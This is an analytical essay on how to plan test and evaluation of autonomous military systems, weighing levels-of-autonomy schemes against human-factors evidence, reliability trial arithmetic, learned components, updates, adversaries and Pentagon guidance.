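Timing her decisions would reveal some of this, but a quick approval isn't always careless, since some targets are obvious. A better test would measure how much the recommendation affects the result. Testers could show 200 officers the same ambiguous image of a lorry, with the program labelling it a rocket launcher for half of them and giving no label for the other half. If 80 of the 100 officers who see the label approve the strike and only 20 of the others do, the label has raised approvals by 60 percentage points.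 Since the image is the same, that difference shows how much of the decision the officers have left to the program. Whether they were right to do so depends on how accurate its labels are, which the testers would have to measure separately.

### Do stage models answer the objection?

Defenders of levels can reply that human-factors researchers addressed this problem long ago. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens use four separate ratings, so a designer can give a machine a high rating for analysis and a low one for decisions. This is a good reply to the claim that every scheme treats autonomy as one quantity. Separate ratings would also improve a test plan, because a planner who saw a high rating for analysis would know to test the software's classifications as well as the approval screen.

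The model can still mix work with authority inside a single stage. The THAAD missile defence system's low rating for carrying out the action describes authority, since a person controls the launch. But once she authorises it, the interceptor flies to its target by itself, so the machine does nearly all the physical work. In the photocopier example, a higher rating at the same stage describes work. A planner who saw only "low" for the action stage couldn't tell whether to test how a soldier performs a manual job or how she decides whether to press a button.

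One could repair the model by recording at each stage who may start the action, who may stop it and who may change its limits. Shneiderman (2020) proposed a simpler approach that rates automation and human control on separate scales, and urged designers to aim high on both. The tripwire gun would score low on both. The patrol vehicle with its approval button would score high on automation and, on paper, fairly high on human control.

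In semi-automatic mode, Patriot could have scored respectably on paper for human control, even with a crew that had learned to trust the icons and had few other sources to check them against. With two separate scales, testers would know they need evidence about human control, but they would still have to get it from trials with real crews, realistic numbers of friendly aircraft and some incorrect icons.

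## Does human performance change predictably with the level?

A level that mixes work with authority could still help a test team if people's performance changed predictably with it. For example, if operators always took longer to recover from a failure when the machine had been doing more of the job, a planner could use the level to work out how much time to set aside for trials in which operators take over. Psychologists have looked for such a pattern since the early 1990s, mostly in simulations of jobs such as flying, air traffic control and running an industrial plant.

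### Taking over from a navigation aid

In 1995 Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris published a much-cited experiment on what happens when automation fails. Students worked through navigation problems, one group unaided and the others with an expert system, a program that applies rules taken from human experts. Depending on the group, the system gave advice, acted if the participant agreed, acted unless the participant vetoed it, or did everything alone. Then the system failed and everyone had to decide without it. Endsley and Kiris measured how long the decisions took and how well people understood the situation.

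Participants who understood less also took longer to decide after the failure. According to MITRE, a US research organisation that reviewed the history of cockpit automation, the share of correct responses was highest under manual control and lowest under full automation. Endsley and Kiris thought that people lost track of the problem when they watched passively, and did so less when they kept some control. This supports the Pentagon guidebook's advice to test how supervisors respond when a human is on the loop. But the students had only one task, and a test team can't use their reaction times to predict how many seconds the patrol vehicle's supervisor will need.

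### Eighteen experiments together

Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens, Huiyang Li and Dietrich Manzey combined 18 such experiments in a 2014 meta-analysis. They ranked the machines in each experiment by "degree of automation", using the four stages in Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens's model, from acquiring information to carrying out an action. A machine ranked higher if it did more at the same stage, helped at a later stage, or both. Working without a machine always ranked lowest.

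These rules can't rank every pair of machines. One version of the patrol vehicle might filter its camera images on its own but never recommend a target, while another might show the operator every image and suggest whom to shoot. The first does more at an early stage and the second more at a later one, so neither has the higher degree of automation. None of the 18 experiments compared machines like these, but a test team might have to.

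One of the four researchers assigned the ranks from reports of finished experiments, and two others checked them. The ranks apply only within an experiment, so the highest-ranked machine in one study might do less than the lowest-ranked machine in another. A planner couldn't look up the patrol vehicle's rank to predict performance.

The researchers then ranked the results and used a statistic called Kendall's tau to measure how closely the two rankings matched. Tau compares every pair of conditions and ranges from −1 to +1. If each step up in automation significantly improves performance, tau is 1. If the most automated of three conditions gives better results than the other two, which tie, tau is about 0.82.

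| Measure | Studies | Average tau | What the separate studies found as automation rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | +0.51 | Better in 12, no relation in 3, worse in 1 |
| Performance after the automation failed | 9 | −0.34 | Worse in 5, flat or better in 4 |
| Workload, as rated by the operators | 12 | −0.24 | Lower in 6, no relation in 4, higher in 2 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 | Lower in 5, no relation in 4, higher in 2 |

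Wickens and his colleagues call this pattern the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. More automation helps while it works and makes things worse when it fails. The benefit is much better established than the costs. The researchers used one-sided tests, which count only evidence in the predicted direction. That is defensible because they had made the prediction beforehand, but with the more common two-sided tests, only the improvement in routine performance would have been statistically significant at the 5% level.

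Some studies differ sharply from the average. Endsley and Kaber's *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) reports the experiment that introduced their ten-level taxonomy. In that experiment, higher automation went with higher workload and better awareness, and performance after failure hardly changed. A planner who relied on the average would have predicted all three results wrongly.

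A tau also doesn't measure the size of an effect. Two conditions that differ by half a second produce the same tau as two that differ by half a minute, as long as both differences are statistically significant. When a vehicle is eight seconds from a ditch, a half-second delay is minor, but a half-minute delay means an accident.

### When the machine starts recommending actions

According to the meta-analysis, people perform worse after an automation failure when the machine had been helping them choose what to do as well as understand the situation. In the six experiments that compared this kind of machine with one that only helped people understand the situation, the average tau was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after failure. The researchers suggested that choosing an action keeps a person aware of what is going on, so someone who has stopped choosing finds it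 harder to take over.

This is plausible, but −0.90 is weaker evidence than it looks. Only two of the six experiments measured performance after a complete failure, and Onnasch and Manzey were among the researchers in both. The team also analysed these six separately only after looking at the full set, which makes a chance pattern more likely.

Even if the claim is right, this boundary doesn't match the ones testers normally use. Suppose an early version of the patrol vehicle only outlines people on the screen, and the operator decides whom to shoot. Engineers then add software that recommends targets. The vehicle has crossed from analysing information to selecting actions, but it is still semi-autonomous under the Pentagon's directive. Removing the approval button would change the vehicle's category under the directive, but the vehicle would already be well past the boundary in the meta-analysis.

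The researchers used "performance after failure" to mean how well people did the task by hand after the automation broke down completely. They treated following wrong advice without noticing as evidence of poor situation awareness. The −0.34 therefore applies mainly to the vehicle's driving, where a supervisor may have to take over. For the gun, the greater danger is that the software keeps working and recommends the wrong person.

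### Do the results hold for professionals?

Only four of the 18 experiments used anyone other than students, as Jamieson and Skraaning pointed out in their 2018 reply to David Kaber, and one of those four used military personnel doing a task outside their expertise. The taus for routine performance in the four studies were −0.82, 0, 0 and 1, which average close to zero. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that levels might predict performance on simple tasks that students can learn in a few hours, but that there was little evidence that they do so for complex work.

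A tau of 0 can hide a real effect, though, because the method treats any difference that isn't statistically significant as a tie. Endsley later noted that one of the four experiments had only six participants and another had three in each condition. In a third, 20 air traffic controllers tended to do better by hand than with an aid that had become unreliable, but the difference wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.14). This was the only one of the four experiments that measured performance after a failure, so the meta-analysis contained very little evidence about how professionals take over.

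Jamieson and Skraaning had their own reasons for doubt. Their slides, *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (2018), list studies in nuclear control-room simulators going back to 1997. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020), they tested the lumberjack effect with licensed crews in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces a plant's whole control room.

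Eight crews of three carried out test procedures on the plant's pressure relief system. They used a computerised procedure system with a different degree of automation in each of four conditions, one of which was manual. In every scenario, a valve stayed open when it should have closed. Contrary to the prediction, situation awareness rose with the degree of automation. Automation had no significant effect on workload or on how well crews dealt with the valve.

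Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues objected in a 2020 reply, *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, that a plant valve had failed while the procedure system that aided the crew kept working. There is no obvious reason why a better aid should make a crew worse at handling a broken valve if the aid itself keeps working. They thought a proper test would have removed the aid without warning or made it suggest a wrong step.

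They also disputed the measure of awareness. After each scenario, operators judged which of eight plant readings had been important. An operator can know that a valve's position is important without knowing whether it is open. The crews' own ratings also conflicted with the awareness scores. Crews reported more trouble staying involved in the task when there was more automation, as the lumberjack effect predicts.

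Eight crews may also have been too few to detect an effect. Suppose more automation slows down three crews in four. A simple two-sided test that counts how many crews got slower would be significant at the 5% level only if all eight did. The chance of that is 0.75^8, or about 10%, so about nine studies in ten would miss the effect. Jamieson and Skraaning's analysis was probably more sensitive than that, but a null result from eight crews is still weak evidence that there is no effect.

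Endsley agreed with most of these objections but not the one about the valve. She thought such equipment faults were typical of many real automation failures. She added that crews who had already seen one stuck valve would hardly be surprised by the next, and that they had no competing work to distract them. On balance, the experiment shows that professionals can use a highly automated aid and still handle a fault elsewhere in the plant, but it provides much less evidence about what they do when the aid is wrong.

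Balfe and colleagues, in *Impact of Automation* (2015), studied another complex job, railway signalling. Perceived workload fell as the level of automation rose, both in normal running and during disruption, and performance varied least between participants at the highest level. These results favour automation, but here too the disruption seems closer to a fault in the system being controlled than to a failure of the automation.

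### Do levels predict, or only describe?

Results varied between experiments on the same kinds of levels, and in a 2018 paper Kaber argued that researchers needed much more detailed accounts of how people respond at each level. Jamieson and Skraaning quote him as saying that descriptions of levels have "little import in terms of systems design" if they can't be connected to observed performance.

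Kaber (2019), in *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods and future research directions*, proposed keeping levels but adding detail to them. For automated cars, for example, he wanted the description of each level to include its expected effects on the driver's performance, workload and awareness, in both normal and abnormal conditions. That would be close to what a test planner needs, but someone would have to collect the data first. Jamieson and Skraaning doubted that anyone would, since the data were still largely missing after 65 years of research on dividing work between people and machines. They thought the concept was faulty and that finer levels would not fix it.

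Other researchers were less pessimistic. In *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, Wickens (2017) replied that he could meet some of Kaber's concerns by simplifying the model in some places and elaborating it in others. According to Kaber, Endsley replied that levels are useful but designers need a model that covers more factors, including the interface. In her slides, *Situation awareness and the future of automation*, she treats level as one design choice among several.

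Endsley later defended the lumberjack effect as a claim about probability. A higher level makes people more likely to lose track of what is happening and fail to recover, but this won't happen in every study, so a few contrary results can't refute the claim. She also pointed to a list of 26 aircraft accidents and incidents involving automation, in 58% of which the crew had lost awareness or fallen out of the loop. These cases show that the problem also occurs outside laboratory studies of students. But the list leaves out flights where the automation failed and the crew coped, so it can't show how much the risk rises with the level.

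Endsley's defence is convincing but limited. She acknowledges that the effect of the level also depends on whether people have competing tasks, how clearly the screen shows what the machine is doing, and whether the task is continuous control or working through a checklist. Two supervisors could be at the same level and differ in all three. The level may indicate whether performance is likely to improve or worsen, but a test planner who needs to know by how much has to measure it.

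Airlines ran into a similar problem. Jamieson and Skraaning cite a US aviation report on several airlines that had based their cockpit policies on a strict hierarchy of automation levels. Pilots can combine the autopilot, automatic throttle and other features in many ways, and several of these airlines decided that the hierarchy didn't exist. They changed their policies to let pilots choose whatever combination suited the situation.

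Kaber recommends the original levels for the concept stage of a project and his more detailed version for the detailed design stage. For test and evaluation, he recommends other methods, including coactive design.

### Choosing trials from this evidence

Onnasch and her colleagues found no degree of automation low enough to bring benefits without drawbacks. Test teams should therefore include unannounced failures, even at low levels of autonomy, for any function in which a person is supposed to catch a mistake or take over.

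The team can reasonably use the boundary between analysing and selecting to decide where extra trials are worth the money, as long as it treats the boundary as a hunch to check. When engineers add target recommendations to the patrol vehicle, the team could show operators the same recorded scenes with and without recommendations, some of them deliberately wrong. It could then switch the recommendations off without warning and see whether operators who are used to them spot an intruder more slowly than operators who never had them.

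The team also needs to decide what should fail. A supervisor might face a steering program that freezes, one that keeps running but steers toward a ditch, or a burst tyre while the program works correctly. Good results in one of these trials don't predict good results in the others, and this was the main dispute over the nuclear experiment.

People often miss a machine's first failure and do better once they have seen one. If the team stages ten faults in an afternoon, the last nine will test a supervisor who is expecting trouble. The most informative failure is the first one a supervisor sees, after hours in which nothing has gone wrong, so each supervisor can provide only one. The team would need many supervisors, which is expensive, but repeating the trial with the same few would probably make the vehicle look safer than it is.

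The team is most likely to misjudge the supervisor's situation awareness if it waits until the end to ask, because by then the supervisor may have worked out what happened. It would get a better answer by pausing the simulation just after the fault and asking where the vehicle is. Nobody can pause the vehicle in a live exercise, so the team could ask by radio, though the question might alert the supervisor to the fault.

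Supervisors should also have their usual other duties during these trials. The review *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving* (2014) found that drivers' awareness deteriorated, compared with manual driving, when they did unrelated tasks. Vasta and Biondi (2025) note in the introduction to their meta-analysis, *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, that some studies found poorly balanced mental workload in partially automated cars, while others found about the same workload as in manual driving.

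Recent military research has looked at differences that a level would not capture. A 2026 report from the US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory (USAARL) describes an experiment in which 24 Army aviators flew four sessions on a multitasking simulator with automation that adapted to their workload. The researchers varied whether the display explained what the automation was doing and why, and whether the pilot chose to hand over a task or the system forced the handover. They measured workload, awareness, trust, performance, heart activity and eye movements. A team testing the patrol vehicle could use the same four combinations to compare ways of giving control back to the supervisor, even though he would be on the loop in all of them.

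Students could still be useful early in testing. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) ran three large experiments to work out how to study control-room tasks with novices, and a test team might similarly use students to find a confusing button before trained guards are available. But students can't show how a guard with two years on the night shift will behave. She may notice at once that the vehicle is taking an odd route, or she may have stopped watching it because it has never gone wrong.

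## What besides the level determines how much testing is needed?

Once a team has chosen its trials, a system's level of autonomy helps little in deciding how many to run and in what conditions. Six other factors matter, and two systems at the same level could differ in all of them: how much harm an error can do, how wide the operating envelope is, whether the system contains learned components, how often engineers change it after fielding, how an enemy adapts to it, and how many other systems it works alongside.

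### How many trials can show that errors are rare?

The more harm an error can do, the rarer it has to be. A base commander might accept occasional mistakes from a patrol vehicle that carries only a loudspeaker, but want an armed vehicle to make no more than one mistake per million judgements. If the software makes 5,000 judgements a year about whether someone at the fence is hostile, that limit would allow about one mistake every 200 years.

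The number of trials follows from a short calculation. Let R be the system's reliability, the probability that it gets through one trial without an error. If the trials are independent, it gets through n of them without an error with probability R^n. The team wants a test that a system with a reliability of only R would rarely pass. For a confidence of C, its probability of passing must be no more than 1 − C:

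R^n ≤ 1 − C

Taking logarithms gives n ln(R) ≤ ln(1 − C). Since R is less than 1, ln(R) is negative, and dividing by it reverses the inequality:

n ≥ ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

At 95% confidence, ln(1 − C) is about −2.996. For a reliability of 0.99, ln(R) is about −0.01005, so the team needs 299 trials without a failure. For 0.999, it needs 2,995. The patrol vehicle's operators had to reject the same numbers of wrong proposals in the earlier example. Showing an error rate of no more than one in a million would take about three million trials without a failure, or nearly six years at one a minute, day and night.

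The test often fails systems that meet the requirement. A system with a true error rate of one in 200, half the permitted rate, would pass all 299 trials only about 22% of the time. To have a 90% chance of passing, a system would need an error rate of about one in 2,800. The team could decide beforehand to allow one failure, but the test would then need 473 trials.

Weapons that contain explosives already have to meet requirements that no feasible number of trials could confirm. *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems* (Sparrow, Tate and colleagues, 2018), a study from the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), a non-profit research organisation, notes that analysts typically have to show that the chance of a catastrophic failure is below one in a million or one in 10 million. They rely on analysis because they can't set off enough weapons to measure the chance directly.

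When an error could kill someone, a team should repeat its trials of the function that could cause the harm. It should also stage the most dangerous situations, such as a child climbing the fence, which might never come up in a month of ordinary patrols. A planner can't tell from the level of autonomy when this extra testing is necessary.

### What the formula assumes

The formula only works if the trials are independent. Suppose a team shows the patrol vehicle's detector ten scenes, 30 times each. If the software always gives the same answer to the same scene, the 300 results provide only as much evidence as ten trials. Ten trials without a failure show a reliability of about 0.74 at 95% confidence, well below 0.99.

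Spreading the trials over ten vehicles wouldn't help if they all ran the same software. Sparrow and colleagues warn that machines with the same design and training are likely to fail in the same way, possibly all at once. Ten human guards might all miss an intruder too, but they would be less likely to do so for the same reason.

The trials also have to include the conditions of real use in roughly the right proportions. Suppose the detector fails once in 1,000 trials in clear weather and once in 20 in fog. If only 2% of the trials are in fog, its overall error rate in the test will be about 0.2%, and it will have a better than even chance of completing all 299 trials without an error. At a coastal base with fog 40% of the time, its error rate would be about 2%.

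The team could use weather records to correct for fog, but no records show how often a vehicle will meet a guard in a rain cape carrying a ladder. Sparrow and colleagues think the relevant proportions are likely to be unknown for autonomous systems even when there is no enemy. A team can still use the formula to see when it has too few trials, but reaching 299 trials doesn't prove that it has enough.

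### Where the level enters the calculation

The level matters because a person may catch some of the machine's errors. If the machine errs with probability p and a supervisor catches a share c of the errors, the probability that an error takes effect is

p(1 − c)

If a system gets 2% of its decisions wrong and a supervisor catches 90% of those errors, two errors remain per 1,000 decisions. If the supervisor catches only half, ten remain, five times as many. With no supervisor, all 20 remain. A planner can tell from the level of autonomy whether anyone is there to catch errors, but not what share of them that person will catch.

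People sometimes assume the wrong value for c. In 2018 a self-driving Uber car under test killed a pedestrian who was crossing the road at night. The car nominally had a human on the loop, but as Sparrow and colleagues note, the safety driver inside was unable to intervene in time.

The team can't work out c from the machine's performance either, because c depends on what kinds of errors the machine makes. Suppose the software makes 20 errors in 1,000 decisions. The supervisor catches the 18 obvious ones, such as mistaking a bush for a person, and misses two subtle ones, so c is 0.9. If engineers remove half the obvious errors, p falls from 0.02 to 0.011, but c also falls, to about 0.82, because the supervisor now catches nine errors out of 11. The two subtle errors still get through. A planner who multiplied the new p by the old share of missed errors, 0.1, would wrongly conclude that the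 system had become much safer.

Testers therefore need trials both with and without the supervisor. *Trustworthy Autonomy* (Porter, Bieber and colleagues, 2020), another IDA study, points out that testers can't learn how the machine would do alone if a person intervenes, or how well a person could intervene if none takes part. If the supervisor halts the patrol vehicle two metres before a ditch, testers don't find out whether it would have stopped by itself.

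Measuring the machine's error rate (p) separately from the share of its errors that the supervisor catches (c) can save a lot of time. Suppose a team wants to show with 95% confidence that an uncaught error occurs in no more than 0.002 of decisions. If it tested the vehicle and supervisor together, it would need 1,497 trials without an uncaught error. If it tested them separately, it would need 183 trials without a machine error to show that p is below 0.02, and 36 staged errors, all of which the supervisor catches, to show that c is above 0.9, for a total of 219 trials. Each part is tested at 97.5% confidence so that the combined result is still at least 95%. This saves time only if the staged errors are as hard to spot as the machine's own and the supervisor isn't expecting them, which the experiments on supervisors suggest is difficult to arrange.

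When the machine's errors would be too dangerous to allow even in a trial, Porter and colleagues recommend treating the system like a medical resident, a junior doctor who takes on riskier procedures as she demonstrates her skill. The military would first field only the least risky capability, under supervision, while the software recorded what it would have done with the riskier ones. The patrol vehicle could patrol for six months without ammunition and log each time it would have fired. Testers would learn a lot about p but less about c, because an operator who knows the gun is empty may not watch the screen carefully.

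### Wide operating envelopes

A wider operating envelope means more conditions to test. For a vehicle that patrols a lit warehouse, 299 trials might be enough to show a reliability of 0.99. An outdoor vehicle at the same level of autonomy might face four lighting conditions, five kinds of weather and three seasons. That makes 60 combinations, and 299 trials in each would come to 17,940.

Few programmes could afford that many live trials. A team would normally search for troublesome combinations in simulation and save its live trials for those and for the limits of the system's operating envelope. Sparrow and colleagues consider such searches essential for complex systems because, they argue, there are too many possible combinations of sensor inputs, stored data, missions and actions for testers ever to try even a representative sample.

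A programme can reduce the testing needed by narrowing the claims it makes about a system. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) suggests requiring testers to specify a bounded mission and set of behaviours for an AI agent before testing begins. Their confidence in the agent would then apply only to a particular role, such as advising or planning, under stated assumptions. The idea comes partly from automated driving, where engineers define the conditions in which a feature is meant to work and then check that it works in them. A role such as advising overlaps with a level of autonomy because it indicates roughly who makes the decisions, but agents in the same role can have different bounds. An agent that advises on fuel deliveries in peacetime has a much narrower mission and set of behaviours than one that advises on where to attack.

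### Learned components

Testers can cover a wide range of conditions with fewer trials if they understand how the system makes its decisions. Porter and colleagues compare a simple landmine that responds to pressure with a complex one that combines data from several kinds of sensor. Both decide without an operator whether something is a valid target, so testers need to measure the same thing for both. But engineers know exactly what sets off the pressure mine, so they can test it with a few weights and infer how it will respond to others. They can't make such inferences about the complex mine until they understand how it combines its data, so they have to test it in many more conditions.

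The same goes for other machines that rely on a simple threshold. Anti-lock brakes release and reapply automatically, too fast for a driver to intervene, yet Sparrow and colleagues think such systems generally pose no new problems for testers. A learned model that only suggests how hard the driver should brake would be harder to test, even though the brakes would have a high level on the 1978 scale and the model a lower one.

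Nobody can tell how a learned component will behave by reading its code, so testers need hidden test data and a record of the system's output at each step. If the patrol vehicle drives into a ditch, the camera might have failed, the model might have classified the ditch as a shadow, or the route planner might have received the ditch's position but rated it shallow enough to cross. The crash looks the same in all three cases, but more training data would probably fix only the second.

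Testers may need a good contract as well as good instruments to get that record. According to Porter and colleagues, companies' proprietary claims had already made several otherwise transparent systems black boxes to their testers. A transparent system that testers aren't allowed to look inside needs nearly as many trials as an opaque one, and a planner couldn't tell this from its level of autonomy or its design.

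### Updates and enemies

A count of successful trials applies only to the software version that the team tested. If engineers update the patrol vehicle's detector five times a year without changing the vehicle's level of autonomy, repeating 299 trials for each version would take 1,495 trials a year. It makes sense to run most of the repeats automatically on recorded scenes, then hold a few live trials of whatever the update was meant to change.

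Systems that learn after fielding are even harder to test, because they can change without anyone issuing an update. The Department of Defense cites a 2023 international declaration, endorsed by 58 countries, under which military leaders should check, for example through monitoring, that self-learning or continuously updated systems haven't lost critical safety features. Porter and colleagues also propose that testers measure how easily a system can be modified. Tailoring a model too closely to one task can raise its score on that task but make it expensive to upgrade or use for anything else. For example, a detector that scores 98% at a desert base might need complete retraining to work at a base with trees.

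An enemy can make old test results unreliable even if the software never changes. Suppose the detector fails to recognise people who carry a large striped umbrella. In ordinary trials this might cause one error in 10,000, but an enemy who discovers the flaw will give every intruder such an umbrella. The formula's assumption that trials are representative then fails, because the enemy picks the conditions in which the system does worst.

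Adversarial tests can find some of these weaknesses before an enemy does. Porter and colleagues suggest also comparing how quickly an adversary can find a new way to exploit a system with how quickly engineers can counter it. If a team playing the enemy needs two weeks to find a new weakness after each repair, and engineers then need six weeks to fix it, the vehicle is vulnerable for six weeks in every eight. Cutting the repair time to one week would reduce this to one week in three. Testers can measure both times in an extended exercise, although a real enemy may be faster or slower than the team imitating it.

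### Many systems at once

A group of systems can behave badly even if each one passes its own tests. Suppose each patrol vehicle has a rule to back away when another comes within five metres. A vehicle on its own never uses the rule, and two manage well enough. Four that meet at a narrow gate might all keep backing away and leave the gate unguarded. Researchers call this emergent behaviour, which is behaviour that appears only when the parts interact.

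The number of possible interactions grows faster than the number of systems. Four vehicles form six pairs and 20 form 190, not counting interactions among three or more. Testers can explore many of these in simulation, but Porter and colleagues also want regular joint exercises in which different autonomous systems and people operate together. They favour making one organisation responsible for this work, since a programme manager whose own vehicle works has little reason to pay for testing it with another programme's drone.

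Most autonomy levels don't indicate how many other systems are involved. The Air Force's Autonomous Control Levels are an exception, because an aircraft has to coordinate with others to be rated above level 4. But even these levels wouldn't indicate whether an aircraft shares its airspace with another service's drones that it was never designed to work with.

### A defence gun and an image classifier

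Two hypothetical systems on a warship illustrate how far these considerations can outweigh the level. One is a close-in defence gun that shoots at incoming missiles by itself once the crew has switched it to automatic. Its software uses fixed limits on an object's speed, course and distance. The other is a machine-learning classifier that searches drone and satellite images and recommends land targets to an analyst, who can reject any of them.

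| | Defence gun | Image classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Decision authority | High: fires without approval | Low: an analyst decides |
| Harm from an error | It could shoot down a friendly aircraft or let a missile through | It could lead to a strike on civilians if the analyst misses the error |
| Operating envelope | Fast objects approaching one ship | Vehicles and buildings in any terrain, season or light |
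| Learned components | None | Nearly the whole system |
| Changes after fielding | Occasional adjustments to the limits | A newly trained model every few months |
| Enemy adaptation | New missiles and decoys, probably over years | Paint, nets and dummy vehicles, possibly within days |
| Other systems | The ship's radar and nearby aircraft | Many kinds of camera, and whatever software receives the targets |

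A planner who considered only decision authority would test the gun more than the classifier. This makes some sense because nobody reviews the gun's decisions. If no more than one wrong decision in 10,000 may take effect, the gun has to meet that limit by itself, and showing with 95% confidence that it does takes 29,956 trials without a failure. If an analyst catches 90% of the classifier's errors, the classifier can err once in 1,000 decisions. Showing this with the same confidence takes 2,995 trials without a failure, plus some trials of the analyst.

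A full set of trials is larger for the gun, but the classifier can need more trials in total because it has to work in more kinds of conditions. If the gun needs one full set in calm seas and another in rough seas, its total is 59,912. If the classifier needs a full set in each of the 60 combinations of light, weather and season, its total is 179,700. Engineers also have to repeat many of the classifier's trials each time they retrain it.

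A trial of one system may cost far more than a trial of the other, so the totals don't show which is more expensive to test. Feeding an image to a classifier costs almost nothing once someone has labelled it, while firing at a target drone is expensive. However, because the gun follows simple rules, the team can run most of its trials on a computer. With 20 values each for speed, course and distance, there are only 8,000 combinations to check, and live firings can then confirm that the radar and the gun behave as they did in the simulation.

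The gun's narrow task can also become harder, for example if the warship moves from the open ocean to a busy strait with airliners overhead. The gun's envelope then widens, and the team has new testing to do even though the gun's level of autonomy hasn't changed. The Patriot batteries in Iraq also had a fairly narrow task, and they shot down two friendly aircraft in crowded skies.

### Systems that definitions of autonomy leave out

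Officials can't choose tests by level unless they recognise that a system has one. Porter and colleagues argue that broad definitions of AI and autonomy often exclude systems that would be difficult to test, and that programmes don't identify themselves as having such systems. When the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center asked procurement programmes whether they involved AI, none said they did, although the center itself counted several hundred. They acknowledge that budgets or politics may have influenced the programmes' silence, so it doesn't prove that the definitions were at fault. But a test office that relied on programmes to classify themselves would have missed all the programmes the center counted.

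They also object that the Pentagon's weapons directive classifies a weapon by how the military intends to use it, while testers need to know what it can do. Whether a weapon should be allowed to operate alone depends on how far people can trust it in various conditions, which they can't know until they have tested it. The level may therefore depend on the test results, in which case a planner can't wait to learn the level before choosing the tests.

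This is a serious problem for new kinds of systems, but if officials settle the intended level early, a team can reasonably plan its first trials around it. If the results are poor, officials can lower the level, for example by adding an approval button, and then test the button. The original plan would therefore need room for changes to both the level and the tests.

Porter and colleagues would replace the single label with a list of the decisions a system makes in each task. It may set a goal, judge the current situation, or choose the next action. If the patrol vehicle hears a noise, it might decide to investigate (a goal), decide that the shape by the fence is a person (a judgement), and decide to turn left (an action). They think testers understand the choice of actions best, since an autopilot, for example, either holds its altitude or doesn't. They warn against ranking the three by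 risk, because mistaking a civilian for a soldier can be as dangerous as setting a bad goal.

The pressure mine is autonomous by their definition because it determines whether a target is present. The definition is deliberately broad, so a planner who used it would have to look at many simple systems that need no special tests. That seems a smaller problem than overlooking a difficult system, since checking that a mine responds only to pressure takes very little time.

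The Department of Defense's 2025 guidebook is narrower. Besides the simple automatic systems and decision aids already mentioned, it excludes the automation of tasks in human-operated systems, AI that works outside an autonomous system, and commercial systems not intended for military use. The department said it did this partly to limit the document's length, so the exclusions don't imply that these systems are easy to test.

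The warship's image classifier falls outside the guidebook's scope because it is a decision aid. The gun might too, if officials decide that fixed limits on speed, course and distance don't count as complex rules. A learned program that keeps an army lorry in its lane while a soldier drives would probably also fall outside, as task automation, although it could be much harder to test than the gun's program.

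### Does a higher level mean more testing in practice?

In *Unmanned and Autonomous Systems of Systems Test and Evaluation*, Ferreira, Valerdi and colleagues (2010) wrote that testing becomes "enormously more difficult" as systems approach full autonomy, but they cited an earlier article for this and did not measure it. They also reported on an August 2009 workshop at Fort Hood, Texas, where people from military test and development organisations listed their 14 main challenges. These included constraints such as budgets and airspace, inexperienced testers, too much data and undesirable emergent behaviour. None concerned the level of autonomy, and many would apply equally to a crewed aircraft.

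This may reflect the machines of the time. In slides on the same research project, Valerdi (2010) described autonomy as "not a key consideration" in testing unmanned systems at that point, but expected it to become a central challenge.

The closest thing to direct evidence comes from an attempt to predict the cost of testing. In *Cost and Risk Considerations for Test and Evaluation*, Deonandan, Lane and colleagues asked ten people with at least ten years' experience in the field to rate how much various factors affected the effort of testing groups of unmanned and autonomous systems. The number of systems had the highest average among 28 technical factors, at 4.7 out of 5. The degree of autonomy of the individual systems came 17th, at 3.7, which was still above the researchers' cut-off of 3.5 for a high impact. These ratings are the opinions of ten people rather than measurements of effort,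 and asking about groups of systems may have encouraged them to think about the number of systems.

Deonandan's 2011 thesis, *A cost model for testing unmanned and autonomous systems of systems*, developed a formula for estimating the hours of work a test would take. Level of autonomy is one of its 20 cost drivers, and a higher level multiplies the estimate. The multiplier is based on an assumption that more independence from people means higher costs, not on a comparison of past tests. Deonandan and colleagues had noted earlier that this kind of model needs about five data points for each variable. The cost drivers alone would therefore require data from around 100 past projects, but the thesis had complete data from only one.

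That project was an Army test of 20 systems, mostly new, which took six months and 16,000 hours of work and was never finished. The systems had a high level of autonomy, but they also had complex missions, harsh environments and more than six test sites, so nobody could tell how much of the effort was due to autonomy. Planning took 85% of the hours and running the tests only 2%. One unfinished project can't establish that this split is typical, but if it is, doubling the number of trials might add little to the total hours, and the number of trials would be a poor guide to how much work a test needs.

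No published study appears to compare the test effort, the cost or the number of faults found for military systems at different levels. Such a study would be hard to do well, because systems at higher levels also tend to be newer and more complex. Researchers could get around this by testing two versions of one vehicle, with and without an approval button, and recording the cost of each test programme and the faults found.

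There also seems to be no study of whether military testers agree on a system's level. The nearest evidence is from software development. *You Shall Not Pass!* (2026) asked developers how much autonomy they would accept from AI in various parts of their work, and researchers classified the answers on a five-level scale. The researchers agreed very closely, with a weighted kappa of 0.94, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

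Raters of military systems might agree less often than these researchers did. The researchers were classifying written answers about what people would accept, whereas a tester has to rate a machine with many functions, whose behaviour in the field may not match its specification. The researchers also allowed labels between two levels for answers that fit neither. With their weighting, a one-level disagreement on a five-level scale counts only a sixteenth as much as a four-level one. But one level can matter a great deal to a test planner, since on the 1978 scale it can separate a gun that waits for approval from one that fires unless someone stops it.

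## What other bases are there for choosing tests?

Planners can also choose tests based on what could go wrong, what the system has to do, or what makes it hard to test. In its 2024 manual on AI-enabled and autonomous systems, the Department of Defense already bases the scope of operational testing on what could go wrong, using two risk assessments that don't start from a level of autonomy.

### Choosing by risk

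DoD (2024) describes both assessments in a companion manual, DoD Manual 5000.100. The risk-based level-of-test assessment determines how much independent testing a programme needs before each major decision, and how much data it can reuse from earlier tests. The department lists nine factors that might matter, including how complex the system is, how good its requirements are, how closely the test environment matches real operations, and how well contractor and government teams have already tested it. Another factor is the "degree of user engagement". Because it appears alongside items such as contractor support, it more likely refers to how much troops have taken part in the programme than to whether a human is in the loop or on the loop.

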